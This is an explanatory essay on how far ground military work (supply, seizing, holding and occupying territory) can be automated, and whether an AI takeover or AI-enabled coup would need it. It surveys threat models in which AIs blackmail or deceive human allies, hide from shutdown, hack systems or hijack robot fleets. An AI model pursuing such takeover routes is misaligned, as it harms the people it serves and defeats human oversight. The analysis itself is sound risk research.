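# Ground control and occupation: whether they are the last military tasks to be automated, and whether an AI takeover would need them

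## What armies do on the ground and what automating it means

In ground operations, armed forces take land, hold it and rule the people who live on it. The US Army calls the capacity to do this landpower. Sauer and Kaiser's *Changing the Strategic Dialogue* discusses the official definition, which is the ability "by threat, force, or occupation" to gain, sustain and exploit control over land, resources and people. Many analysts expect soldiers to keep doing this work in person long after machines have taken over most of the fighting in the air and at sea. That expectation now matters outside military planning too, because the need for soldiers on the ground might hinder an attempt to seize power by an AI system, or by a few people with an obedient one.

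Armies have used bomb disposal robots for decades, but other ground robots have spread slowly. *Uncrewed Ground Systems*, a report by Sarah Grand-Clément and Theò Bajon for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), found that ground robots were less developed than those used in the air and at sea. Their main military use was still detecting and disposing of mines and improvised bombs. The interviews for the report ended in February 2022, before Ukraine's army began sending ground robots to the front in large numbers.

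An uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) is a wheeled or tracked land vehicle with nobody aboard, steered by software or by a remote operator. "Ground robot" is a broader term that also includes walking machines, such as humanoids.

### One village, five kinds of work

In a hypothetical example, one army holds a village of a thousand people and another wants to take it. The village lies along a road, with a bridge at the far end. The attacker has five kinds of work to do there: supply and evacuation, strike, seizing, holding, and occupying.

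Supply and evacuation start before the attack and continue for as long as troops are there. Troops near the village need ammunition, water, food and batteries every day, and somebody has to bring the wounded back. Most of this work is driving and carrying along a route the enemy watches, with lifting at both ends.

Strike means hitting the defenders from a distance. *Tactical Mission Tasks* (2013), an appendix to the US Army's field manual, calls the ground version "attack by fire", which means engaging an enemy without closing with him. The attacker has to find a target and get a weapon within range of it, but doesn't have to enter the village.

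Seizing the village means taking it by overwhelming force from defenders who resist. Under the manual's definition, the enemy can no longer fire directly on a place once a force has seized it. The force then clears the place by killing, capturing or driving out every enemy soldier, which takes thorough reconnaissance and a lot of time. In the village, the force has to deal with stairs, cellars, locked doors and rubble, and tell a man who is surrendering from one who is reaching for a rifle. Other units usually follow to do the work that the advance leaves undone. The manual lists guarding prisoners, clearing obstacles, recovering losses and controlling displaced civilians among their tasks.

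Holding means keeping the village against counterattack, a task the manual calls "retain". A unit with this task expects the enemy to attack and prepares for a fight it cannot easily break off. It needs surveillance and weapons that work through the night and the winter, as well as regular resupply. It can hold the village without people in the houses if its weapons keep the enemy out.

Occupying the village means governing and policing the thousand people who live there. (The manual uses "occupy" more narrowly, for moving into an area without opposition, but here it has its ordinary meaning, as in the occupation of a country.) Soldiers or police run checkpoints, search houses, settle disputes and look for villagers who are working for the other side, of whom there may be very few. According to research cited in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, by the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas,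 the Vietcong were satisfied with one or two secret collaborators in a hamlet that the government controlled. Finding two people among a thousand depends mostly on what the other 998 are willing to say. Occupying also takes more work the more inhabitants there are, whereas the work of seizing grows with the number of defenders.

Automation of these tasks was very uneven when Grand-Clément and Bajon wrote. Their list of eight military functions for uncrewed ground systems includes logistics, reconnaissance, mine clearing, search and rescue and, for armed machines, strike. It does not include seizing, holding or governing territory. Major Patrick Hinton, a British officer, made a similar distinction in *Uncrewed Ground Systems*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. He judged the machines too slow and too poor at navigation for close combat on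 foot in difficult terrain, and advised armies to use them in rear areas and at a distance from the enemy.

### Destroying, denying and controlling

An army that can destroy a village, or kill anyone who drives along its road, has a great deal of power over it. Whether the army controls the village depends on the meaning of "control", which military writers use in at least two ways.

The thinner meaning of control comes from doctrine. *Tactical Mission Tasks* defines controlling an area as keeping enough physical influence over it to prevent the enemy from using it, or to create the conditions that friendly operations need. A force can do this by stationing troops there or by dominating the area with weapons. The enemy may still shell the area and even have some soldiers inside it, but cannot move ground forces through it. By this standard, which leaves out the villagers, a battery of guns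 or a team of drone pilots ten kilometres away could control the village without a single soldier in it.

Control in this thin sense comes close to what strategists call denial. *Legacies Worth Considering* (Zilincik, 2026) traces the idea to naval thought. Writers on sea power distinguished securing one's own sea lanes from disrupting the enemy's, and later theorists applied the distinction to air and space. Denying control means limiting the enemy's freedom of movement. In that tradition, armed forces usually deny control when they are too weak to take it, and they often treat denial as a first step towards taking it. In the village, denial means that the defenders cannot bring a truck over the bridge, though the attacker cannot use the bridge yet either.

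J. C. Wylie, a US Navy officer, argued in *Military Strategy* (1967) that the aim of war is some measure of control over the enemy, so a strategist has to ask when destruction, or the threat of it, will produce that control. He thought air power theorists had skipped this step by assuming that destruction from above could control a people. In his view, "the man on the scene with the gun" finally decides a war, and this man "is control."

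In the Modern War Institute's *From Middle-earth to Ukraine*, Joe McGiffin applied the argument to the Russian invasion of Ukraine. He wrote that battlefield success does not produce political results by itself, and he cited Ukraine's refusal to concede the territory that Russia occupies as evidence.

Wylie's sentence means both that somebody with a weapon must be on the scene and that this somebody is a man. In 1967 there was no reason to separate the two. An armed robot on the village street would meet the first condition but not the second, so the sentence cannot settle whether a robot would be enough. Wylie was also less absolute than the line suggests, since he allowed that control may be indirect or partial and need not be military.

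Kalyvas explains why presence matters. He defines control as the extent to which an armed group can "establish exclusive rule on a territory". Such rule "presupposes a constant and credible armed presence", because an armed group can only make believable threats where it stays, and its absence encourages rivals to move in. Civilians then tend to cooperate with whoever is there, often regardless of their prewar views. In one small town in northern Spain, deeply divided before the civil war, the Nationalists took control as the war began. They killed or removed the local Republican leaders and drafted the young men. The number of townspeople who skipped their Easter religious duties, which Kalyvas reads as a rough sign of political sympathy, fell from 302 in 1936 to 58 in 1937. He also quotes a British officer who observed that Greek villages on or near Macedonia's main roads tended to collaborate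 with the German army. In Rhodesia, roadside villages saw soldiers more often than guerrillas, and the guerrillas were quicker to brand those villages as sell-outs.

Kalyvas accepts that fear alone will not sustain rule in the long term, and he stresses that violence works best when it falls on the right people. He quotes John Paul Vann, a US adviser in Vietnam, who ranked the airplane as the worst weapon for such a war and preferred a knife or, failing that, a rifle, because "you know who you're killing." A small drone with a camera is much closer to Vann's rifle than a 1960s bomber was, because its pilot can follow one person down a street, though somebody still has to tell the pilot which person to follow.

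Later research treats presence and rule as less closely linked. *Social Control in Civil Wars*, a 2023 article, separates control of territory from control of people, which it defines as access to them and their resources. An armed group can have one without the other. It may hold an empty corridor for smuggling drugs, or it may tax people outside its territory, as the Taliban did before it took Afghanistan in August 2021. Full sovereignty requires both kinds of control. An attacker who drove out all thousand of the village's inhabitants would have to hold the land but not govern anyone, which would be far easier to automate. A network of frightened or sympathetic residents can also extend an armed group's rule to places where it has no garrison.

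### Three meanings of "automated"

Saying that an army has automated one of these tasks can mean that nobody is aboard the machine, that nobody is steering it, or that nobody has to load, repair and recover it. Most public claims about battlefield robots mean only that nobody is aboard.

Grand-Clément and Bajon note that taking the crew out lowers or eliminates the risk to the operator's life and frees space for cargo or weapons. But the typical remote-control system they describe still includes "an operator and wider crew", along with an interface and a communications link. The link is a weak point because an enemy can hack it or jam it by drowning out the radio signal.

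Engineers call a machine autonomous when it carries out a stated task, such as driving to a point or aiming at a target, without a person guiding it. A machine can be autonomous for some tasks and not others. For example, an uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) may drive itself to a bridge and then wait for a soldier to decide whether it fires. An autonomous vehicle can also carry people, as a self-driving car does.

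Doing without people entirely is much harder, because someone has to charge the batteries, lift the crates, replace thrown tracks and drag the machine out of a ditch under fire. Hinton calls the engineers and other support staff behind ground robots "the invisible tail". The robots often need transport to get around the battlefield, and he warns that managing them "may, in fact, require more soldiers." He advised pooling the larger ones, as armies do with aircraft, so that small front-line units can request them without having to look after them.

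A task can need just as many people after its vehicles become uncrewed as it did before. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten pickup trucks supply the village, each with a driver and a guard aboard and one mechanic behind the lines, for a total of 30 people. The army replaces the trucks with ten UGVs, each of which needs an operator in a cellar some kilometres back, a drone pilot to watch the route ahead, and a technician for batteries and repairs. Nobody rides to the village any more, but the job still employs 30 people.

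In general, the number of people needed is v × (o + s), where v is the number of vehicles, o is the number of people who operate each one and s is the number who support each one. Better autonomy reduces o. If the UGVs can drive and scout for themselves and one supervisor watches all ten, o falls from 2 to 0.1 and the total drops to 11. Better driving software can't bring the total below 10, because the vehicles still need their ten technicians. To go lower, an army would have to make its machines more reliable or build other machines to load and repair them.

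Hinton was writing about machines still in trials. An army that ran thousands of identical UGVs could probably support each one with fewer people, though we would need evidence to say how many fewer. The other tasks also involve people supporting uncrewed machines. The tracked gun covering the bridge has nobody aboard, but a soldier may be aiming it remotely, and two more may crawl out at night to reload it.

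### AI takeover and AI-enabled coups

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. People might help bring it about, knowingly or not, but they would not control the result.

In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group uses AI to seize a state. The AI follows their orders and does work that in earlier coups required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials.

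The speed of ground automation might matter to coups because soldiers can refuse orders. A general who wants to control a village or the capital has to find people willing to threaten their fellow citizens in the street, and some of them may go home or change sides. Robots that could seize and hold buildings would remove that obstacle even if they still needed mechanics, since plotters could choose a few loyal mechanics and keep them away from the violence.

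Relying on human mechanics is a bigger problem for an AI acting on its own behalf. The people its machines depend on could stop those machines, so the AI would have to pay, deceive or coerce them for as long as it needed them. Only a self-sufficient AI, one whose systems and machines could maintain and expand themselves without human labour, would avoid this problem. If AI became very good at planning, persuasion and hacking while ground robots lagged, it might still need people for a time to do anything that required force on the spot. How much safety that would provide depends on whether taking power requires such force, and Wylie's allowance for control by other means is a reason to doubt that it does.

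One danger can also lead to the other. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a human attempt at such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI systems, those with aims their makers did not intend, to take power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and they could not easily use other people to keep the AI in check during it.

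## Three views on ground automation and AI takeover

Slow progress in ground robots would limit an AI takeover only if ground work is the last military work to be automated and seizing power requires it. Some writers believe both claims. Others accept that ground robots lag behind but think they are catching up quickly. A third group thinks the lag hardly matters for takeover, because an AI could take power without occupying anything.

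### Soldiers last

RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the American research institute, calls the capture a milestone but cautions against reading too much into it. It predicts that ground robots will support infantry rather than replace it for the foreseeable future. Most of the robots run on wheels or tracks, which are cheap and easy to repair, but these robots cannot follow a soldier who climbs, jumps or wades while carrying a load. Most also need a link to an operator. Jamming, bad weather and hills interrupt radio links. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits the robot's range, and a blast can cut it.

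A robot that drove itself would not need the link, but navigating a battlefield takes a lot of computing. Engineers can put the computer on board, which makes the robot more expensive and complicated. They can also keep the computer elsewhere and send the results over a link, but then the robot depends on a link again. The argument rests partly on price, and onboard computers get cheaper, so it supports a delay in automation better than a permanent limit, and the commentary claims only a delay.

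Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, is more sceptical. In *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), he argues that AI will not replace human commanders or combatants. He interviewed 123 insiders from the American, British and Israeli military and technology sectors, according to *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026), a review of the book in Jacobin. He concluded that AI mainly supports human decisions in planning, targeting and cyber operations.

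King's doubts about automating ground combat start with data. In *AI At War* (2023), he wrote that machine learning depends entirely on its training data and fails when the world changes even slightly. He saw no obvious data for teaching a drone swarm to fight in a town, where soldiers mix with civilians and the situation keeps shifting. His claim that machine learning is this brittle is probably the weakest part of his case today, because it fits AlphaGo, which plays one board game, better than the general-purpose models that came later.

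King's other reasons concern people more than software. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Urban Battle*, an article from about 2021 for the military site Wavell Room, he argued that the population, the armies and their weapons shape a battle in a city, and that new weapons change only the last of these. Cities are growing while armies such as Britain's shrink, so small forces end up in slow sieges over a few strongpoints. He wrote that drones and AI can help in these sieges only if troops are present to hold ground and deal with the inhabitants. He found it hard to see those conditions changing fundamentally within twenty years.

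In *The UK is gearing up for autonomous warfare* (2025), a response to a British defence review, he stressed that about 300,000 Ukrainian and 400,000 Russian combat troops were fighting in a war full of drones. He argued that even autonomous swarms would need programmers and operators behind the front.

RAND and King write about war between states. Around 2023, the journalist Timothy B. Lee made the corresponding argument about AI takeover in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He argued that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them.

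In a reply to readers, Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers, which would still have to build an army. A large factory would need a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would figure out what they were making, and some would report it. Building the factory on a deserted island would first require a port and an airport. Small secret workshops could make small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war. Lee expects that somebody would notice and stop the AI long before it became a global threat.

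But he agrees that people would be in trouble if they had already put AI in charge of everything, which is why he wants to keep it away from weapons and key infrastructure. So his argument covers an AI that has to build its own army, but not one that can take over an army of robots that governments have built.

### A gap that is closing

Governments have strong reasons to build ground robots. James Chaney, a US Army acquisition officer who specialises in robotics, made the military case in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argues that aerial drones can see and strike troops almost anywhere near the front but cannot guard a supply route or occupy a crossroads. Small drones usually fly for less than an hour, and carrying cargo or armour shortens the flight. A ground vehicle can carry far more, stop behind cover and stay for hours or days. One US Army transport robot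 carries up to 1,000 pounds and can operate for 72 hours without resupply. Chaney concludes that although drones have changed warfare, uncrewed ground systems will determine who wins.

Like Wylie, Chaney believes that control requires presence, but his phrase for what must be present, "something that can move into that space, remain there", could describe a machine. He expects machines to carry supplies, sensors and weapons so that crewed forces can manoeuvre again under drone surveillance, not to replace those forces. He also grants that the air is much simpler to navigate than the ground. His article is good support for the claim that ground robots will be decisive, but only weak support for the claim that they will soon hold a village by themselves.

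John Severini, a doctoral student at Georgetown University, argues in *War by Other Means* (2026) that a shortage of soldiers gives armies a reason to use robots before the robots are as good as people. Ukraine is losing people to the war, ageing and emigration, so even an inferior robot is worth having if it preserves soldiers and workers. Russia can mobilise more men and has less access to advanced electronics, so it may choose differently.

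A rough calculation shows that a supply robot can be worth using even if it is lost far more often than a human driver. Let p be the chance of losing the driver on a supply run and V the amount the army would pay to avoid that loss. Let q be the chance of losing a robot on the same run and c its price. If both deliver the same load at the same running cost, the robot is the better choice whenever q × c is less than p × V. Suppose, with invented figures, that the enemy destroys a $20,000 robot on one run in four and kills a driver on one run in fifty. Robot losses then average $5,000 a run, so the robot is worth using if the army would pay more than $250,000 to save a driver, even though the robot is lost more than twelve times as often.

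The calculation works for driving, where a failure means losing a machine and its load, but less well for holding a trench, because a failure there may also mean losing the trench.

Better AI also encourages the automation of ground combat. Payne (2020), a scholar at King's College London, accepted that ground robots were clunky and that "only infantry can hold ground", but still expected AI to move people away from combat, beginning with robots inside human platoons and squads. Severini recounts that a Ukrainian brigade has since taken Russian positions near Lyptsi with no Ukrainian soldier on the battlefield. According to Chaney, the US Army has cut two and a half years from the test cycle of its next transport robot, which it wants to carry up to 2,500 pounds and depend less on remote control.

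If the gap closes, draft-dodging, desertion and mutiny stop being a problem for the state, as Severini notes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who builds a totally loyal force of drones and robots and uses it to suppress uprisings. It adds that insiders or foreign enemies might capture such a force through a backdoor or a cyberattack. A separate RAND paper, on robotics and frontier AI, warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving AI-enabled adversaries. An AI that hijacked those robots would not need to build its own in secret factories, which Lee thinks somebody would notice.

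### Power without occupation

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, doubts that a hostile AI would need bodies of its own to begin with. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes an AI that can do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. He estimates that its makers could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves.

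Karnofsky then argues that so many skilled AIs could act in the physical world without bodies. They could earn money, recruit or blackmail human allies, and operate machines remotely. Their allies could rent property and servers where the AIs would be safe from shutdown. From there the AIs could develop weapons, or break into enough computer systems to disable everyone else's. He assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs coordinate with one another and want to overthrow humanity, and he asks only whether they could win.

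In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs eventually acquire factories, robots and weapons. He and Lee disagree mainly about whether AIs could do so before anyone stopped them. Other writers think an AI might govern through human politicians and never need its own army.

### How the lag can be real and still not matter

King and Karnofsky can both be right, because King writes about which jobs machines can do and Karnofsky about which jobs a takeover requires. The conclusion that slow progress on ground robots will prevent a takeover in the meantime depends on two claims. The first is that seizing, holding and occupying ground will be the last military tasks machines take over. The second is that an AI cannot take power until machines can do these tasks. RAND and King support the first claim. Karnofsky argues against the second, so evidence of robots stuck in mud or cut off by jamming does not count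 against his argument.

Soldiers may still search the houses and guard the bridge in the village, as King expects, while AI at their headquarters assembles the intelligence and drafts the options. At the launch of King's book, the panellist Simona Soare suggested that AI might soon frame, and perhaps even determine, how a commander sees a situation, according to the University of Exeter. If she is right, an AI with its own aims could steer those soldiers without any robots on the ground. But soldiers who found out where their orders came from could refuse them, so the lag in ground automation would make a takeover less secure without ruling it out.

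N is more plausible for a human coup, since plotters usually have to control buildings and streets quickly. The pace of ground automation may therefore matter more for AI-enabled coups than for a takeover by AI itself.

### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the disagreement about timing is about what causes the lag. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation about self-sufficient AI, one speaker leans towards the view that software limits robots more than their bodies do, and thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. The speaker allows that robot hands may also lack dexterity and touch, which roboticists still debate. If software is the bottleneck, better AI could improve many existing robots at once and the gap might close suddenly, whereas better bodies would have to be designed and built. The speaker supposes that factories make 10,000 robots a year.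 At that rate, making a million would take a century, but if output doubled every year, the total would pass a million in the seventh year.

Whether robots can hold ground depends partly on what counts as holding it. Keeping enemy vehicles off a road (control in the thin sense) is easier than keeping a position through weeks of attacks. If soldiers still have to come forward to reload and repair the weapons, the army has moved its infantry back a little but not replaced it. King would expect this arrangement to remain normal, while Payne would see it as a stage on the way to fewer people in combat.

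Sources agree less on whether robots can police people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a dictator who needs machines that can put down an uprising. King doubts that machine intelligence can cope with the ambiguity of operations among a city's inhabitants. These may be different tasks. A robot can enforce a curfew by threatening anyone who goes outside, but that does not help it find secret collaborators. A regime that only wants to keep people off the streets needs much less from its robots than one that also wants informers, taxes and working factories.

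What a takeover requires depends on whether the AI would rule through people or kill them. An AI that ruled through people could leave them to run the power stations and repair the servers, but it would lose that workforce if it killed everyone. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post, argues that an AI planning to kill everyone would have to build robotic infrastructure first, probably including humanoids to operate machinery made for people, not to fight. According to the post, the AI would probably be most vulnerable to attack during this construction. Lee thinks people would notice a build-up on that scale in time to stop it. Karnofsky thinks that human allies could hide it behind ordinary property deals, and that governments might hesitate to attack by the time the threat was clear.

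## Why land is harder for machines than air or sea

How quickly better AI could help ground machines catch up with aircraft depends on how much of their lag comes from software rather than from mud, hills and the limits of radio.

Aircraft and boats move through mostly empty space. According to the trade publication Army Technology, they can navigate relatively unimpeded, while land vehicles have to steer around obstacles and cope with many kinds of terrain. A ground robot therefore has to assess nearly every metre of ground before driving over it.

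### Judging the ground

A driver needs to know whether the ground ahead will bear the vehicle's weight. On soft soil, this depends mostly on how deep the wheels sink and how much they slip, according to *Predict the Rover Mobility over Soft Terrain using Articulated Wheeled Bevameter* (2022). Both are hard to judge from a distance because they depend on what lies under the surface. *One year in a forest* (Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues, 2026) describes a half-tonne robot's trips through a Canadian forest in every season. In November it crossed 40 cm of fresh snow without trouble, but in April its wheels spun in snow of similar depth, because wet spring snow does not pack down and grip. Measuring depth alone would not have predicted the difference.

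Ukraine's mud causes similar trouble. After rain, the heavy soil can clog a robot's running gear and leave it stuck, the commander of a ground robot unit told Euromaidan Press in *"Future of war" meets Ukraine's black soil*. He added that many models work well in trials but fail on their first real mission.

Ditches are hard to detect from the ground because only the top of the far wall is visible from a distance. Engineers call holes, trenches and drop-offs "negative obstacles". If a sensor is at height h and a ditch of width w is at distance d, the line of sight over the near edge meets the far wall at a depth of about w × h / d. For a sensor 1.5 m up and a ditch 1 m wide, only the top 7.5 cm of the far wall is visible from 20 m away. The full height of a 1 m rock is visible from the same distance, and a camera directly overhead would show the whole ditch.

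Speed makes late detection more dangerous. The braking distance is v² / (2μg), where v is the speed, μ the grip of the tyres and g the acceleration due to gravity. If μ is 0.5, a vehicle at 10 m/s (36 km/h) needs about 10 m to stop, and one at 20 m/s needs about 41 m. *AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-fifth-scale truck that drives itself off road at 6 to 10 m/s. Above about 10 m/s, the truck's motion smears its sensor readings, and obstacles come into range too late for it to react.

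Speed can also determine whether a ditch is an obstacle. *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026) describes a vehicle that can jump a ditch if it approaches fast enough, where ordinary planning software would take a long detour. When the researchers set the jumping vehicle's software to plan for a slow vehicle, it planned a route around the ditch.

Tall grass causes the opposite problem, because it looks solid to a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. *PIVOT* (Jiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a wheeled robot that judged terrain by shape alone. On a 221 m stretch of grass, it drove only 12% of the way without human help. The researchers then had the robot send its lidar images to GPT-5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, whenever it could find no path. GPT-5 estimated how much power, vibration and wheel slip to expect, and the robot drove the whole stretch without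 human help. On the full 1.3 km route, which included woods and buildings, human interventions fell from 11 to 3.

This is good evidence that software is a large part of the problem, since the improvement came from a model not built for driving. But the full route took 65 minutes, at about a quarter of walking pace, and the robot needed an internet connection to reach GPT-5. The model also predicted wheel slip less well than power use or vibration, which fits the trouble with snow and mud.

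A robot that drives through grass can hit whatever the grass hides. *Mapless, Stabilizing, and Anti-Stuck Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots* (Číhala, Sarga and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with a log hidden in tall grass, where the robot's lidar could not detect it. With the best map-based controller, the robot got stuck on the log. The paper's own controller, which used no terrain map, got the robot over it. This controller checked whether the robot was still moving and, if not, pushed four small tracked arms called flippers against the ground to lift the body free.

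Settings that keep a vehicle from stopping for grass also make it more likely to drive into logs, and no single setting prevents both errors. *Autoware in Construction* (2026), a paper on adapting self-driving software to off-road sites, describes the same trade-off on rough ground. With one group of settings the standard software treated bumps as obstacles, and with another it treated small rocks as ground. A method better suited to rough terrain classified the uneven ground as ground and still detected a mannequin, a vehicle and vegetation.

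Rubble and stairs also make it physically hard for robots to move. Číhala and colleagues note that ordinary wheeled and tracked robots cannot climb an obstacle taller than their leading wheel. Flippers help, but most software for controlling them needs a map of the ground under the robot, and the robot's body blocks its sensors' view of that ground. So the software has to combine earlier sensor readings with an estimate of how far the robot has moved since. On loose rubble the tracks slip, and the estimate drifts. The researchers tested stairs only in simulation, and the only obstacle in their physical tests was a pallet. Robots can also use legs, but UNIDIR describes legged robots as generally slow, power-hungry and mechanically complex.

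A machine can fail to navigate a route it has already mapped if snow changes the terrain, and heavy shelling could change it faster. In the forest where Boxan and colleagues ran their tests, flat snow gave cameras little to track. One navigation program found 56% of its visual landmarks in the lower half of the image in summer, but only 1.8% in winter. That half matters most for measuring forward movement. Lidar was less affected by the seasons, but it failed on a route recorded 113 days earlier, in a place where snowbanks had since grown to as much as 3 m. It worked again once the researchers filtered out everything lower than 1.5 m above the sensor.

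A view from above solves some of these problems. In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026) planned a robot's routes from satellite images and aerial lidar. On four routes, operators had to step in twice, compared with 14 times when the robot relied on its own sensors. The overhead data showed quarries that are hard to detect from the ground, but not a heap of sand that had appeared after the data was collected. In *When to Ask for Help* (2026), a ground robot requests a drone's overhead view only when it is unsure of the way. Progress in automating aircraft can therefore also help machines on the ground, as long as the drone can stay overhead and communicate with them.

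### Breakdowns, batteries and bystanders

A robot that gets stuck often needs a person to free it. Over the year, Boxan and colleagues recorded 62 occasions when their robot had to rock back and forth in snow before it could continue, and 18 small collisions, mostly with boulders and small trees. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) reports a long test drive in which people stepped in eight times, five of them because the tyres could not grip wet ground. In those five cases, better tyres would probably have helped more than better AI.

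When a ground robot fails in a war, the person who steps in may be in danger. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine bomb disposal specialist, wrote for the Modern War Institute about operating a robot in Afghanistan in 2013. When it lost contact behind a building or in a ditch, the team leader had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that one officer in Ukraine said robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five in some conditions. He blamed both Russian drones and rough terrain, so the figure does not show how much terrain alone contributes.

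Batteries limit ground robots. UNIDIR found that ground systems need a lot of energy, and that tracks, which suit soft ground, use more power than wheels. In Boxan and colleagues' tests, the robot used about twice as much power on tracks in winter as on wheels in summer, and battery failures ended three outings early.

Onboard computers use energy too. Rana and colleagues report that the computers on some full-size self-driving off-road vehicles draw about 7 kW. At that rate, they would use 168 kWh in a full day, more than twice what a typical electric car battery holds. But the energy needed is falling quickly, and the team's own small truck runs all its driving software on one compact board.

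Energy matters more for long drives over soft ground than for guarding a position because, as Chaney noted, a parked robot can stay in place for hours or days.

Civilians create a different kind of difficulty for ground robots. In Jiao and colleagues' test, the robot stopped at a human dummy and asked for an operator, as a careful designer would want. But an enemy who knew that rule could stop a convoy by standing in the road, and a robot that drove on instead might kill a civilian. Detecting a person is also much easier than telling whether they are a farmer, a scout or a soldier trying to surrender. Aircraft and warship crews face this problem too, but a robot in an inhabited street faces it at nearly every door.

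### Keeping the radio link

Most military ground robots depend on a radio link, and being close to the ground is bad for radio. On perfectly flat land, the curve of the Earth limits the range. With heights h1 and h2 in metres, the greatest distance between two aerials is about

d ≈ 4.12(√h1 + √h2) km.

The Earth's curvature limits line-of-sight radio range between two aerials to about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) km, where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in metres. The 4.12 comes from the size of the Earth, plus an allowance for the way air bends radio waves slightly downwards. If an operator has a 10 m mast and the robot's aerial is 1 m above the ground, the limit is 4.12 × (3.16 + 1), or about 17 km. For a drone flying at 100 m, it is 4.12 × (3.16 + 10), or about 54 km.

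On real ground, a robot loses radio contact far more easily than a drone because obstacles can block its signal. If the robot is 5 km from the mast, the straight line between their aerials rises only 9 m over that distance. At 500 m from the robot, the line is just 1.9 m above the ground, so a bank or a low wall could block it. For a drone 5 km from the mast, the line would be 91 m up at the same distance from the drone, well above almost any tree or house. Some signal gets through or around obstacles, so the robot's link may fade rather than vanish.

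Bidochko (2026) writes in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that many early Ukrainian robots had a control range of only 2 to 5 km. Supply and evacuation routes through the kill zone, the belt where drones can hit almost anything that moves, now reach 15 to 20 km or more. Even on flat ground, a 20 km radio link would need a mast about 15 m high, which the enemy could easily spot. Units therefore switch between radio and three other kinds of link.

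A fibre-optic cable solves the jamming problem but, according to RAND's commentary, limits the robot's range. To travel 20 km and return, a robot that lays cable in both directions has to carry 40 km of it.

A satellite link is not limited by the horizon. Ukrainian units use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, but Rivero reports data rates as low as 10 megabits per second, which result in poor video. According to Bidochko, the uplink is often too slow for continuous video from armed robots, even without interference. Since mid-2026, Russia has also fielded jammers that target Starlink's frequencies.

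A relay drone can pass the signal to the robot from above the hedges. At 100 m, it could in theory reach the robot from about 45 km away. But the enemy can shoot the drone down, and it usually needs another operator. Bidochko gives 15 km/h as a typical top speed for ground robots, so travelling 20 km each way would take at least 2 hours 40 minutes. The relay would need at least three small drones in succession to cover that time, because each flies for under an hour.

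Autonomy can make a lost link less serious. Army Technology describes a South Korean robot that tries to reconnect when it loses its signal and drives back to where it started if it cannot. That takes far less intelligence than fighting without an operator, and it could save many vehicles.

### Off-road driving tests

In March 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles on a desert course about 230 km long. The best vehicle covered less than 12 km. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a course of about 210 km. Stanford University's winning car took just under seven hours, an average of about 31 km/h. The organisers supplied the route as closely spaced satellite navigation points, so the vehicles had to stay on the track and avoid obstacles but did not have to choose their own route across country.

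DARPA's later programme, RACER, removed much of that help. It aimed to build driving software that would work on any suitable vehicle without satellite navigation or a mapped route. The courses for its first field experiment, in March 2022, were up to 5 km long, according to DARPA (2022). Army Technology reported that in the third experiment the vehicles completed more than 55 driverless runs of about 6 to 18 km and reached 40 km/h.

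The fourth experiment, in Texas in late 2023, was harder because the teams had never driven there and had no practice runs. According to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024), uncrewed buggies drove more than 240 km in total, at up to 48 km/h, past trees and ditches, and through creeks. They did equally well at night.

The programme's last trials were closer to military work. In October 2025, US Army engineers fitted a large tracked RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield, according to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026). In November, soldiers playing the enemy in an exercise sent RACER buggies on long-range scouting missions. The programme's manager said retraining the software for new terrain now takes a day instead of weeks.

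Neither of these last two announcements gives figures for how often people had to step in. University researchers usually report this, though they test over much shorter distances. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026), which used courses of 250 to 400 m, counts an intervention when the robot is about to enter dangerous terrain or has chosen a route that would force it to turn back.

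| Test | Distance | Speed | Average distance per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACER buggies, late 2023 (DARPA) | over 240 km in total | up to 48 km/h | not given |
| Viswanath and colleagues, own sensors only | four routes, 1.9 km in total | up to 7 km/h | 135 m |
| Viswanath and colleagues, with overhead maps | the same four routes | up to 7 km/h | 876 m |
| Jiao and colleagues, shape only | 1.3 km route, five times | about 1.7 km/h | 69 m |
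| Jiao and colleagues, with GPT-5 | the same route, five times | about 1.2 km/h | 413 m |

A supply robot would need far lower intervention rates than these to work alone. If interventions happen at random, the chance of finishing a route of length L without one is e^(−L/m), where m is the average distance between interventions. For a 90% chance of completing 15 km, m has to be about 142 km, roughly 160 times the best figure in the table. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because researchers often step in as a precaution, interventions tend to cluster in a few places, and a robot that repeats a route can learn to avoid those places. But the trials also had no mines, jamming or enemy drones.

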